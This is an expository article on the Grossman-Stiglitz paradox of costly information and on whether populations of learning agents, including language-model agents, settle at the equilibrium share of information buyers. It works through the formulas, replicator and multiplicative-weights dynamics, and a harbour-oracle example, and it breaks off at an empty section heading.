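# Costly information and the stability of learning AI agents: the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox as a test

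## What is the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox, and what would count as stable?

The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox is that a market price cannot fully reveal costly information about an asset's value, because if it did, no trader would have a reason to pay for that information. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed this in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, which challenged the efficient markets hypothesis, the view that prices at any time reflect all available information. The argument also applies to other settings where some agents spend resources to gather information and the rest can infer it from what those agents do, such as groups of AI agents that see one another's answers.

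The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox arises in a market for a single asset of uncertain value. Any trader can pay a fixed cost, c, for a signal, which is a piece of information about that value, such as a crop survey or the result of a drug trial. Traders who pay are informed. The others are uninformed and have only the price to go on. When informed traders see good news, they buy and push the price up. An uninformed trader who knows this can infer the good news from the high price. Using the signal in this way without paying for it is called free-riding.

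If nothing except the signal moves the price, each price corresponds to exactly one signal, and uninformed traders can infer the signal exactly from the price. Informed traders then pay c for no advantage, so each would do better to stop paying. But if nobody pays, the price carries no information. Unless c is very large, a trader would then gain by buying the signal and trading on it against the uninformed. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent would gain by changing what it does, so this market has no equilibrium.

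Let λ be the share of traders who pay for information, and let G(λ) be the net gain from paying, which is what an informed trader earns above an uninformed one after the cost, c. The difficulty is that, without noise, G jumps from a positive value when λ is zero to −c for any λ above zero. It never equals zero, so there is no share at which paying and free-riding are equally good. Gale and Stiglitz (1989) restated the consequence in a footnote to *A Simple Proof That Futures Markets Are Almost Always Informationally Inefficient*: a fully efficient market could reflect only information that costs nothing.

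Grossman and Stiglitz resolve the paradox by adding noise, random variation in supply that keeps uninformed traders from telling whether a high price reflects good news or a shortage. With noise, the gain from paying for information changes gradually as more traders pay, instead of jumping, so the market can reach equilibrium with some traders informed and others not. They called the result "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Negative feedback keeps it in place, because paying for information becomes less profitable as more traders do it. They gave two reasons for this. More informed trading makes the price a better guide for everybody else, and more informed traders have to split the gains from trading against fewer uninformed ones.

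### A hundred agents and one oracle

A simple example without a market produces the same contradiction. Suppose a hundred AI agents must each report every morning whether a harbour is open to ships. A right answer earns 1 point. The agents all run on the same language model, and without help they all answer "open", which is right on six days out of ten. Each may also query an oracle (a costly source of correct answers), in this case a harbour master who charges 0.1 points and is never wrong. The agents post a first answer, a public tally shows how many posted "open" and how many "closed", and each agent then commits to a final answer.

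Like the price in the Grossman-Stiglitz model, the tally reveals paid-for information to agents that didn't pay. Unaided agents always post "open", so a single "closed" must have come from the oracle. A free-riding agent therefore answers "closed" if anyone has posted it and "open" otherwise, and it is right every day as long as another agent has paid. It then earns 1.0, which is 0.1 more than the 0.9 a paying agent earns. If nobody pays, every agent averages 0.6, and one that started paying would gain 0.3.

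The paradox may not hold with only a hundred agents, because a single agent can affect what the price reveals. Suppose exactly one agent pays for information. It earns less than the others, but its earnings would drop to 0.6 if it stopped, so an agent that understood its position would keep paying. Grossman and Stiglitz ruled this out by assuming that each trader is too small to affect what the price reveals. Muendler (2007), in *The Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, dropped that assumption and found that a finite number of investors can keep buying information even when the price reveals all of it, under certain conditions on their portfolios and on how the signals add up.

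Whether this keeps the hundred agents out of the paradox depends on how they decide. Each round, a switching agent uses its learning rule to decide from past results whether to pay. If the rule is to copy what the higher-earning agents did in the previous round, the lone payer sees ninety-nine neighbours earning 1.0 and stops paying. The rule ignores the agent's own effect on the tally, so it reproduces the assumption that Muendler removed. A small population of simple learners can therefore fall into the paradox even when the same number of strategists would avoid it.

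Two other escapes from the paradox look less useful here. Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, described a market without noise where traders still have an incentive to buy information, as long as the asset's values to different traders are not too closely correlated. In the harbour case, though, the right answer is the same for everyone. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, argued that noise was never needed. In his model, full revelation depends on exponential utility, the assumption that a trader's caution about a gamble does not change with wealth, which Grossman and Stiglitz made for convenience. He showed that under other preferences the price combines traders' separate signals imperfectly, and private information keeps some value. But his traders hold several different signals. When everyone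 who pays for information sees the same signal, as in the 1980 model, there is nothing to combine, and a noiseless price that rises with the signal reveals it whatever the traders' attitudes to risk. His argument could therefore matter for agents that consult different oracles, but it does little for agents that share one.

There is some evidence on whether language models free-ride like this when information is costly. In a game from Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent can keep a local reward or pay for a query that uncovers a hidden hazard in another agent's case. It can then post the hazard on a public board. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol queried in 98.9% of cases when the cost was 0.15 and in 4.4% when it was 0.40. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 100% at no cost to 13.3% at 0.40. Anthropic's Fable 5 also queried less as the cost rose in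 the full game, but in a version with scripted partners it paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off. A single agent that paid regardless would remove the harbour paradox, since the other ninety-nine could free-ride on it indefinitely. However, Malenfant's game differs from the harbour in an important way, because the query helps only the other agent. The results show how agents respond to the cost of asking, but not to the number of others who have already asked.

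Stiglitz has himself applied the 1980 argument to AI. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models news producers who pay to find things out and depend on readers' visits for income. AI systems pass on the findings without sending readers to the producers. When all the news is truthful, and other things are equal, the flow of new information shrinks as people spend less of their search time with the producers. In this model AI systems free-ride on their sources, whereas in the harbour the AI agents free-ride on one another.

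### Three meanings of "stable"

A population of switching agents can be stable in at least three ways, and they are easy to confuse.

The share of agents who pay for information can settle, meaning that it stays roughly the same from round to round and returns to that level if something disturbs it. Mathematicians call a rest point with this property asymptotically stable.

Stability can mean that prices, or the agents' final answers, fluctuate less. This is what people usually mean by a stable market, and it doesn't take into account who paid for information.

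The population can keep tracking the truth, so that its price or answers stay close to what the signal would show. For a price, a natural measure is informativeness, the squared correlation between price and signal, which runs from 0 when the price reveals nothing about the signal to 1 when it reveals the signal completely.

The harbour example shows that the more stable of two populations can be the less accurate one. Suppose all hundred agents have stopped paying and each learns only by copying whoever did better. There is no payer left to copy, so the share stays at zero for good. Every agent answers "open" every day and is wrong on the four days in ten when the harbour is closed. Now suppose instead that the number of payers swings between two and forty from one day to the next. The final answers change whenever the harbour opens or closes, yet all hundred agents are right every day,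 because two payers are as good as forty when the tally has no noise.

Even in the 1980 model, a market can be stable in one sense and less stable in another. Grossman and Stiglitz compared markets that differ only in how noisy the supply is. In the noisier market, more traders pay for the signal, just enough to keep the price equally informative about it. Both markets are in equilibrium, but the price formula implies that the price swings more widely in the noisier one, because a larger share of demand responds to the signal at full strength.

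Trading experiments with AI agents show the opposite case, in which the price is steady but uninformative. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three language-model traders private signals that together determined the answer to a yes-or-no question, and let them trade on that answer. In the two easier set-ups, the median market ended with a probability of almost 1 on the right outcome. In the hardest, it ended at 0.5, no better than guessing. More capable models, which he tested three months later, did not fix the hardest case. They replaced confidently wrong prices with prices near 0.5, which are steadier and arguably safer for anyone who acts on them, but still do not track the truth. The agents failed because they could not work out what the others knew. Reluctance to pay for information cannot explain the failure, because the signals were free.

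Steadiness is therefore a poor goal when the thing being predicted changes. A price that tracks a changing value has to change with it, so the fluctuation that matters is what remains after removing the changes in value.

### Why an equilibrium is not enough

Grossman and Stiglitz wrote very little about how the share of informed traders changes. They said that some individuals switch to being informed if the informed are doing better than the uninformed, and vice versa, but they didn't specify how many switch, how quickly or on what evidence. The rest of their analysis finds the share at which nobody wants to switch and compares that share across markets with different costs, signals and amounts of noise. It does not establish that a population starting at a different share would settle at an equilibrium.

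Negative feedback doesn't guarantee stability, because it determines the direction of change but not its size. Suppose the harbour tally is noisy enough that the equilibrium is ten payers, and twenty agents are paying today. All twenty find out that paying is a losing choice. If one of them quits each day, the number falls to ten and stops. If all twenty quit tonight, nobody pays tomorrow, the tally is worthless, and a hundred agents discover at once that they should have paid. The two cases have the same incentives but different learning rules.

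Something like the second story has happened with language models. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small open-weight model play a version of the El Farol game, in which each agent decides whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. As with paying for a signal, going to the bar becomes less attractive as more agents choose it. Attendance repeatedly rose and fell instead of settling. Ilami and Heydari had tuned the bar's capacity and the wording of the prompt to get this behaviour, because under simpler settings the agents tended to stay at home. The result therefore shows that such swings are possible but is little evidence of how common they are.

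The 1980 model also assumes that traders have finished a second kind of learning. An uninformed trader can free-ride well only if it knows how prices relate to values. Grossman and Stiglitz supposed that such traders had learned all they could about this relation by watching the market through many repetitions, with the share of paying traders held fixed. When agents can switch between paying and free-riding, that share changes, and the relation changes with it. An agent at the harbour that is used to a few others paying learns, correctly, that a tally with no "closed" in it means the harbour is open. Once those others have stopped paying, the same tally carries no information, but the agent has no immediate way to notice and keeps answering just as confidently. So agents must work out both whether to pay and how to read the others, and the answer to each depends on how the rest of the population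 is solving both.

Results on whether learning leads to the 1980 equilibrium are mixed. Routledge (1999), in *Adaptive Learning in Financial Markets*, studied a repeated version of the model under a broad family of learning rules in which better-performing strategies become more common. He found that the Grossman-Stiglitz equilibrium was the only asymptotically stable point, but when agents also experimented at random, whether they reached it depended on properties of both the market and the learning process. Routledge (2001), in *Genetic Algorithm Learning to Choose and Use Information*, simulated traders whose rules evolved by selection and random mutation in a similar market. Some populations reached the equilibrium and others did not, depending heavily on how often the traders experimented and how noisy the supply was.

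## How many agents pay for information in equilibrium?

Grossman and Stiglitz conjectured that their claims hold for markets in general, but they could not prove this. They proved the claims for one market, in which the equilibrium share of traders who pay for information has an exact formula. Agents that switch between paying and not paying would have to settle at that share to match the 1980 result.

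### What the price reveals

Traders in this market divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one. Each unit of the risky asset pays a return u, which has two parts:

u = θ + ε

A trader who pays c observes the signal θ. Nobody can observe ε in advance. The two parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_θ² and σ_ε². The per-trader supply of the risky asset, x, also varies randomly, with variance σ_x². This variation is the noise, and uninformed traders cannot observe it.

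To keep the algebra short, suppose that the safe asset pays back exactly what a trader put in. With a gross return of R instead of 1, the cost c becomes Rc in the results that follow. (The theorems in the 1980 paper have c there, but the paper's own equation for wealth implies Rc.)

Every trader has exponential utility, which means that wealth W is worth −e^(−aW) to them. The number a measures risk aversion. If a trader's wealth follows a normal distribution, maximising expected utility comes to the same thing as maximising average wealth minus a/2 times its variance. An informed trader who holds X units at price P expects a profit of X(θ − P), with variance X²σ_ε². The best holding is therefore

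informed demand = (θ − P) / (aσ_ε²)

An uninformed trader makes the same calculation with only the price to go on:

uninformed demand = (E[u|P] − P) / (a Var[u|P])

Here E[u|P] is the return that the trader expects after seeing the price, and Var[u|P] is the variance that remains. The price has to make total demand equal supply:

λ × informed demand + (1 − λ) × uninformed demand = x

Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, gave a simple argument for what an uninformed trader can learn from this. The trader knows the price, and also knows how much uninformed traders buy at that price. Moving everything the trader knows to one side of the equation leaves

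θ − (aσ_ε²/λ)x

So the price always reveals this mixture of signal and supply. If the price also changes continuously with θ and x, it reveals nothing more. A free-rider in effect sees the signal with a random error added.

The typical size of that error is aσ_ε²σ_x/λ, so it halves when the share of traders who pay doubles. With twice as many informed traders, demand responds twice as strongly to the signal, while supply is as random as before. The error also shrinks when traders are less risk-averse or when less risk remains after they see the signal, because each informed trader then takes a larger position.

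Two ratios simplify the rest:

m = (aσ_ε²/λ)²σ_x² / σ_θ²

n = σ_θ² / σ_ε²

The first quantity, m, compares the noise in the price with the variation in the signal. The informativeness of the price is 1/(1 + m). The second quantity measures the quality of the signal by comparing the part of the return that agents can learn by paying with the part they can't.

### What a paying trader gains

An informed trader still faces the variance σ_ε². An uninformed trader faces that plus the variance of θ that remains after seeing the price, which is σ_θ²m/(1 + m). Grossman and Stiglitz proved that the ratio between the two traders' expected utilities depends only on these two variances, the cost of information and risk aversion. They showed that the ratio is the same at every price, so averaging over prices doesn't change it.

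Converted into money, the result is the net gain from paying:

G(λ) = (1/2a) ln[(1 + m + nm)/(1 + m)] − c

where ln is the natural logarithm. G(λ) is the sure payment that would make an uninformed trader as well off as an informed one. It falls steadily as λ rises, because more payers mean a smaller m. If G is still positive when everyone pays, the equilibrium share is 1. If it is negative even when nobody pays, the share is 0. Otherwise the equilibrium is the single share at which G is zero, and setting G to zero gives

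1 − informativeness = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

In this equation, cost, signal quality and risk aversion determine how informative the price must be. The equation does not include the amount of noise or the share of agents who pay. That share adjusts until the price is as informative as required.

Suppose a = 1, σ_ε² = σ_θ² = 1, σ_x = 0.25 and c = 0.1. Then n = 1, and the right-hand side is e^0.2 − 1, or 0.221. Informativeness is 0.779, which requires m = 0.221/0.779 = 0.284. Since m also equals 0.0625/λ², about 47% of agents pay, and the rest free-ride on a price that captures 78% of the variation in the signal.

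| Paying share λ | Informativeness | Gain before cost | Net gain G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.247 |
| 0.10 | 0.138 | 0.311 | 0.211 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.203 | 0.103 |
| 0.469 | 0.779 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.048 | −0.052 |
| 1 | 0.941 | 0.029 | −0.071 |

A given share of paying agents is the equilibrium when the cost of information equals the gain from it before cost. Everyone pays if the cost is below about 0.029, and nobody pays if it is above about 0.347. Doubling the cost from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the paying share to 0.254 and informativeness to 0.508.

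The incentive to return to equilibrium is stronger when too few agents pay than when too many do. Paying brings a net gain of 0.037 when the share of payers is ten percentage points below equilibrium, and a net loss of 0.025 when it is ten points above. Both amounts are small compared with the random variation in profit from a single round. If supply averages zero, an informed trader's profit at equilibrium has a standard deviation of about 0.59, so an agent that judges by its latest result will often draw the wrong conclusion.

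At equilibrium, traders who pay for the signal are as well off as those who free-ride. *Welfare Analysis under Probabilistic Choices in a Rational Expectations Equilibrium Model*, by He, Shi and Tolotti, points out that informed trading often lowers welfare in models of this kind, because it removes some of the asset's risk and with it some of the return that traders earn for bearing risk. The paper changes one assumption so that traders pay for a chance of seeing the signal, and each further increase in that chance costs more than the last. Traders who see the signal are then better off on average than those who don't. Under some conditions, traders as a group do best when an intermediate share of them is informed, whereas the equilibrium share in the 1980 model does not maximize their welfare.

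### Why less noise means fewer payers

Halving σ_x in the example, from 0.25 to 0.125, halves the paying share to 0.234 and leaves informativeness unchanged at 0.779. Less noise would make the price more informative if the same traders kept paying. But a more informative price shrinks the paying traders' advantage below the cost, so some stop paying until the advantage equals the cost again. This happens when the price is as informative as it was at the start.

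The cancellation works only while some traders are still free-riding. In the example, everyone pays for information once σ_x reaches about 0.533, so no more traders can become informed to offset additional noise. Informativeness falls to 0.5 at σ_x = 1.

The number of payers is therefore a poor guide to how informative the price is. In the example, the share of agents who pay falls to 0.234 if either the noise halves or the cost rises to 0.213. Informativeness stays at 0.779 in the first case but drops to 0.468 in the second.

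A better signal can also reduce the number of traders who pay for it. Suppose the total variance of the return stays at 2, as in the example, while the signal accounts for a growing share of it. When the signal accounts for half the variance, 46.9% of traders pay. That falls to 23.5% when the signal accounts for 90% and to 7.5% at 99%, even though informativeness is then 0.998. Fewer traders pay because those with a very precise signal face little risk and trade on a large scale, so a few of them are enough to move the price to the level the signal implies.

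Very poor signals also attract few buyers, simply because they aren't worth the money. In the example, nobody pays if n is below 0.221. Above that, the share of agents who pay rises with n to a peak of 47.7% near n = 0.74, then falls. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that, in general, the peak occurs where m equals n/(n + 1).

Total trade between informed and uninformed traders also goes to zero as the signal approaches perfection, even though each informed trader wants an ever larger position. The same happens as noise disappears. When information is so cheap that everyone buys it, traders all hold the same beliefs and have no reason to trade. Because running a market costs money, Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a market with very little noise would close for lack of trade before it reached the point where no equilibrium exists.

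### The proof that no equilibrium exists without noise

The formula for G gives a short proof of the paradox, which is Theorem 5 in the 1980 paper. If σ_x is zero, then for any positive paying share, m is zero, the logarithm is ln 1 = 0, and G(λ) = −c.

If nobody pays, the gain is at its largest:

G(0) = (1/2a) ln(1 + n) − c

G is positive at zero whenever e^(ac) is less than √(1 + n), which in the example means a cost below 0.347. At such costs G is negative at every other share, so no share is an equilibrium. At higher costs there is an equilibrium in which nobody pays.

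By the second part of the theorem, there is never an equilibrium when the signal is perfect (σ_ε² = 0). Informed traders then face no risk, so their demand responds without limit to any gap between the price and the true value. Even a tiny share of them makes the price reveal θ exactly, whatever the noise in supply, and again G(λ) = −c. If nobody pays, a single buyer of the signal could make a riskless profit on any scale at the going price, so no cost is high enough to deter that buyer.

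In an infinitely large population, the breakdown occurs only when noise is exactly zero. As σ_x shrinks, the share of agents who pay shrinks in proportion, and informativeness stays at 0.779. In a population of a hundred agents, the problem starts once σ_x falls below about 0.0053, because the formula then gives less than one paying agent, while the actual number must be either one or zero.

### Which assumptions the result needs

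Muendler's market, which has exponential utility but no noise and finitely many investors, presents a similar choice. When investors could only choose how to split their wealth between the two assets, he found a single equilibrium, in which nobody bought the signal. Buying it would have informed everyone at once and raised the expected price of the risky asset, cancelling the benefit. When investors could also choose how much to save, exactly one of them paid in some cases, which is a share close to zero in a large population.

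The number of traders who pay for information also changes when traders know that their own orders move the price. Vives describes a model he developed with Kovalenkov in which the number of informed traders grows more slowly than the market, so the share that pays goes to zero even though the price becomes fully revealing. He also describes an earlier model by Kyle in which informed traders trade smaller and smaller amounts as noise vanishes, so the price does not become fully revealing.

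Noise protects traders who pay for information less reliably than the standard solution suggests. Pálvölgyi and Venter proved that the 1980 equilibrium is the only one in which the price changes continuously, and they constructed others in which it jumps. They divided the combinations of signal and supply into regions and gave each region its own range of prices, with no overlap. An uninformed trader can then infer from the price which region the market is in, as well as the usual mixture of signal and supply, and may be able to tell bad news from a glut. If the regions are fine enough, the price reveals the signal almost exactly despite the noise, and the paradox returns. These equilibria require every uninformed trader to know the boundaries of the regions, and it is hard to see how agents would discover them by trial and error.

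A second price could cause a similar problem without any jumps. Grossman and Stiglitz considered adding an asset that pays 1 if the return u is above average and 0 if it isn't. Uninformed traders would then see two prices with only one source of noise between them. Under weak assumptions, the two prices together would reveal θ, so there would be no equilibrium. Whether an equilibrium exists therefore depends on how much noise there is across everything that free-riders can observe.

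The 2026 argument against exponential utility concerns traders who hold different signals about an asset that pays either 1 or 0. Each trader's belief can be expressed in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of 1 to the probability of 0. If the starting odds are even, the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Under exponential utility, the price, expressed in log-odds, ends up at the average of the traders' log-odds, so anyone can recover the total from it.

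Logarithmic utility is a case of constant relative risk aversion, under which a richer trader stakes the same fraction of wealth on a given gamble. If traders with this utility are equally wealthy and ignore the price when forming beliefs, the price is the average of their probabilities instead. Suppose three of them have log-odds of 0, 0 and 0. The combined evidence is even and the price is 0.5. If they have 2, −1 and −1, the combined evidence is again even, but the price is 0.473. The price therefore depends on more than the combined evidence and cannot reveal it exactly. (The example in the published proof uses log-odds of δ, −δ and 0. This gives 0.5 in both cases and so shows nothing, but the claim itself is correct.)

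A sound proof also shows that exponential utility is the only smooth, risk-averse utility under which demand for such an asset is proportional to the gap in log-odds between trader and price. But the paradox is about traders who do learn from the price, and the results for them are mostly numerical. In solutions for three groups of traders with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the price does not explain about 9% of the variation in the combined evidence. That share falls as risk aversion rises and as the number of separate signals grows.

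Even then, a fully revealing equilibrium exists alongside the partly revealing one under all these utilities. If the price already equals the belief that the combined evidence supports, everyone agrees with it and nobody trades. The case for disregarding this equilibrium assumes that prices change continuously as noise goes to zero, which nobody has proved for this model. The claim that a positive share of traders pays also assumes that the value of a signal falls smoothly as more traders buy one. These arguments make it plausible that some agents would pay for different signals in a market without noise, but they give no formula for how many.

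The equilibrium that a population of learning agents can reach also depends on whether they measure their results in money or in exponential utility. At the equilibrium in the example, payers make more money than free-riders. If supply averages zero, their average profit after the cost of information is about 0.138 a round, against 0.014 for free-riders. The extra profit compensates payers for taking larger risks, which the formula for G takes into account. A learning agent that compares only average profits would ignore those risks. If agents traded as cautiously as before but chose whether to pay by average profit alone, paying would stay attractive until about 75% of them did it, and informativeness would be 0.90.

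## Do agents that adjust slowly reach that equilibrium?

Agents do reach the equilibrium share if they adjust slowly, read the price correctly and respond to what paying for information currently earns. Replicator dynamics is the simplest way to show this. Under this rule, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the population average. Biologists devised the rule for traits that spread through reproduction, but economists also use it for imitation, in which agents occasionally compare results and copy whoever is doing better.

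An informed agent earns G(λ) more than an uninformed one. Since a share λ of agents are informed, the average agent earns λG(λ) more than an uninformed one. Informed agents are therefore ahead of the average by (1 − λ)G(λ), and the paying share changes at the rate

dλ/dt = λ(1 − λ)G(λ)

The factor λ(1 − λ) is largest when half the agents pay, because an agent is then most likely to meet someone who made the other choice. It is zero when everyone pays or nobody does, since nobody has made a different choice to copy.

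In the example from the last section, G is positive when fewer than 46.9% of agents pay and negative when more do. The share who pay therefore rises when it is below 46.9% and falls when it is above. It cannot cross 46.9%, because the rate of change there is zero. A share that keeps moving toward 46.9% without crossing it has to level off, and it can level off only where the rate is zero. So every population that starts with some agents of each kind ends up at the equilibrium.

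This is the basic argument that costly information stabilises a population. It depends on the cost, because if the signal were free, G would be positive at every share and everyone would end up informed.

The return to equilibrium is slower when too many agents pay than when too few do, because the incentive to switch is weaker. In one unit of time, a strategy whose payoff is 0.01 above the average grows by about 1%. The share of agents who pay takes about 17 units to rise from 1% to 25%, but 53 units to fall from 99% to 75%. Close to the equilibrium, the remaining gap halves roughly every nine units.

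The argument needs four assumptions:

- Agents adjust in small steps. If many switch at once, they can overshoot.
- They respond to what paying earns now, not to what it earned when the share was different.
- The net gain from paying falls as more agents pay.
- Uninformed agents already read the price correctly, because the formula for G assumes that they do.

### If the gain from paying rose instead

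Zhang (2026), in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, gives the argument a more general form. His market contains disciplined traders, who process information well, and traders who rely on emotion or rules of thumb. Let x be the share of disciplined traders and x* the share at which both types do equally well. The advantage of being disciplined is then

(b + d)(x* − x)

Here b measures how much disciplined traders profit from the others' mistakes, and d measures how much the others benefit from the disciplined traders' presence, for instance because disciplined traders pull prices towards value. If b + d is positive, disciplined traders earn more than the others when they are scarce and less when they are common. Replicator dynamics then take every mixed population to x*. In Zhang's example, b is 1, d is 0.6 and x* is 0.375. Disciplined traders earn 0.28 more than the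 others when they make up 20% of the market, and 0.2 less when they make up half.

Zhang then reverses the signs of b and d and adjusts the costs so that x* is still 0.375. If disciplined traders start at half the market, they now lead by 0.2, and their lead widens as they spread until they make up the whole market. If they start at 20%, they trail by 0.28 and die out. In both cases x* is an equilibrium, because nobody there gains by switching, but in the second it is a tipping point, where the slightest disturbance sends the population to one extreme or the other. Showing that a population will settle therefore requires checking the slope of G as well as solving G(λ) = 0.

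Zhang assumes the signs of b and d without modeling how prices form. In the 1980 market, the sign follows from how the price forms. G is not linear there, but the proof only requires G to be decreasing. Zhang suggests that the sign could flip if many traders used similar data and models, which is also a concern for AI agents outside markets.

### Learning to read the price

So far, agents have learned only whether to pay for information. Routledge let them also learn how to use the price. Goldbaum's *Market Efficiency and Learning in an Endogenously Unstable Environment* describes this as combining learning and choosing in a single act of imitation. An agent that imitates a successful neighbour copies both the neighbour's decision on whether to pay and the neighbour's way of trading.

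In 1999, Routledge showed that when the share of payers is fixed, any process in which better strategies grow faster than worse ones leads to the same demands as in the 1980 model, so free-riders learn to read the price. He also found that when the share can change, the equilibrium is the only asymptotically stable point. This result is weaker, because it guarantees only that a population close to the equilibrium will return to it. A population that starts far away, with few payers and free-riders who badly misread the price, might not reach it.

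The simple proof doesn't cover agents that also choose among many ways of reading the price, because it relies on there being only two options. With two options, the share of agents who pay for information can only rise or fall, and it moves in the right direction under any rule that favours the better option. Zusai (2020), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, proved that populations settle in a wide class of games where a strategy becomes less rewarding as it spreads. His proof requires each switch to be explainable as the agent's best choice, given some cost of switching and some limit on the available options. Imitation does not meet this condition because agents are more likely to come across a popular strategy, so it can keep spreading even as its payoff falls.

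Agents could also learn to read the price by statistics instead of imitation. Heinemann (2007), in *E–stability and stability of adaptive learning in models with private information*, studied free-riders who update a regression on all past prices and values every round. He found that the equilibrium is always locally stable when the share of agents who pay for information is fixed, which confirmed earlier results by Bray and by Marcet and Sargent. Those papers also found that the equilibrium can be unstable if the asset's return is correlated with its supply.

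The equilibrium is stable because free-riders' mistakes tend to correct themselves. If free-riders read too much into price changes, their trading makes the price overreact to the signal, and they learn from the next round of data to give the price less weight. But the correction can be very large. In the noiseless version of the market in Goldbaum and Panchenko's *Learning and adaptation's impact on market efficiency*, the price equation implies that when free-riders change their weight, the correct weight moves (1 − λ)/λ times as far in the opposite direction. This assumes that free-riders think they face no more risk than informed traders do. When 10% of agents pay (λ = 0.1), the correct weight moves nine times as far. Free-riders who fully adopted the newly correct weight each round would then overshoot by more and more. Regression on all past data avoids this because each new observation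 changes the estimate less than the one before.

Heinemann also let agents decide how precise a signal to buy while they were learning. The equilibrium stayed locally stable as long as each extra unit of precision cost at least as much as the last, although he gave a full proof only for a large number of differently informed groups. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't cover the yes-or-no decision to pay in the 1980 model. Heinemann set that decision aside because smooth decisions are easier to analyse, but they are also less likely to produce sudden shifts. Even with smooth decisions, when he simulated five groups, the price fluctuated more if the marginal cost of precision was constant than if it rose steeply, because a constant marginal cost made agents react more strongly to changes in the value of information.

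### Why experimentation matters

Imitators need to experiment occasionally by trying an option at random. Otherwise, a population in which nobody buys information will never discover that buying it has become worthwhile. But continued experimentation also pushes the population away from equilibrium. To work out when agents still reach equilibrium, Routledge used a method from Binmore and Samuelson that treats the average effect of experimentation as a steady drift added to the learning process.

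A small calculation shows why the answer depends on both the market and the learning process. Suppose that in each unit of time, 5% of agents decide whether to pay by tossing a coin:

dλ/dt = λ(1 − λ)G(λ) + 0.05(½ − λ)

In the example, the share of payers settles at 48%, against an equilibrium of 47%. If supply is half as noisy, though, it settles at 33%, against an equilibrium of 23%. The gap is wider because random choice pulls the share towards one half, and the equilibrium is further from one half when there is less noise. Payers in this less noisy market earn about 0.04 a round less than free-riders, but random choice keeps replacing those who quit.

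Bad experiments with how to read the price are harder to eliminate. In the original example, the best forecast of the return is 0.78 times the mixture of signal and supply that the price reveals. A free-rider that uses 0.88 loses the equivalent of only about 0.005 a round, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Its per-round profit has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so it would need hundreds of rounds to notice the loss. Agents therefore have little reason to abandon small misreadings, and experimentation keeps producing new ones.

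These errors also affect the decision to pay. If free-riders' weights are typically 0.2 too high or too low, they lose about 0.02 a round. Paying spares an agent that loss, so the paying share rises to about 55%. This assumes the errors cancel out across the population and leave the price unchanged. If experimenting agents tend to err in the same direction, they distort the price, and even a free-rider that had learned the old relation perfectly will misread it.

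This fits Routledge's later simulations with a genetic algorithm, where the outcome depended heavily on the rate of experimentation and the noise in supply.

### When the price keeps its own errors

In a market without noise, slow learners can also avoid the breakdown that the paradox predicts, but they don't reach an equilibrium either. If free-riders can infer the payers' information perfectly from the price, G is −0.1 at every positive share in the example. Under replicator dynamics, the paying share then falls from 50% to 1%, or one payer in a population of a hundred, in about 46 units of time.

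Goldbaum and Panchenko found a different outcome when free-riders are still learning to read the price. Their misreadings push the price away from value, and informed traders profit from the gap. As the free-riders improve, fewer agents pay for the signal. But a given misreading then moves the price further, so paying becomes profitable again before the price is accurate. As long as the cost of information is not too high, the share of agents who pay fluctuates as it falls towards zero, but the pricing error never disappears. The error's variance ends up close to aσ_ε²c, which is just enough for informed traders to earn back the cost of the signal. In the example, this would be 0.1, against a signal variance of 1.

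The swings occur because traders compare average profits over the whole past. These averages move more slowly as the record grows, but the share of traders who pay for information still responds to them just as quickly. When paying becomes profitable again, its average profit is still poor, so traders keep giving up on information for some time. Averaging over a long record therefore breaks the assumption that agents respond to current payoffs, even though it looks like a cautious way to learn.

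Goldbaum and Panchenko also tried a rule under which some agents always pick the option with the worse record. In their simulation, the share of agents paying for information settled at about 27% and the pricing error went to zero. The price was accurate because some agents kept paying even though payers lost money on average.

In Goldbaum's market, the share of traders who do research settles, but the price does not. Research costs nothing there, but each trader's findings contain some error. Free-riders have an advantage because the price averages those errors out. The asset's dividend follows a random walk, so each change in it is permanent. Free-riders can learn to read the price only if enough traders do research, at least 25% with the values Goldbaum chose. Below that level, the errors that free-riders introduce grow from one period to the next. The price then becomes less informative,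 free-riders rely on it less, and the errors shrink again.

Goldbaum let traders switch strategies under replicator dynamics, with each strategy judged by its average profit over the whole past. The share doing research settled at about 12%, well inside the unstable region. Traders who did research earned about the same there as those who didn't, so they had no reason to switch, but the price stayed noisy without any outside source of noise. When traders compared only the latest period's profits, the market moved much further into the unstable region, and the pricing errors became large.

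## How fast can agents switch before their choices start to cycle?

Agents that decide in separate rounds can overshoot the equilibrium, as in the harbour example, where all twenty payers quit on the same night. They can also overshoot in the other direction, when too many start paying at the same time after a round in which paying was profitable.

Multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule in game theory and machine learning, makes it possible to calculate how fast is too fast. Each agent keeps one weight for paying and one for free-riding. After every round it multiplies each weight by e^(η × payoff), where η is the learning rate. It then pays with a probability equal to paying's share of the total weight. In a large population whose agents all start with the same weights, this probability is also the paying share, λ. Only the difference between the two payoffs matters, so the log-odds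 of paying change by ηG(λ) each round:

ln[λ_new/(1 − λ_new)] = ln[λ/(1 − λ)] + ηG(λ)

When η is very small, this rule is almost the same as replicator dynamics, with each round counting as η units of time.

In the running example, a signal costs 0.1 and 46.9% of agents pay for it in equilibrium. If 40% are paying now, each of them gains 0.024. With η = 5, the share paying rises to 43% and continues to rise slowly towards equilibrium. With η = 40, the share goes to 63%, then 28%, then 91%, then 42%.

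### The critical learning rate

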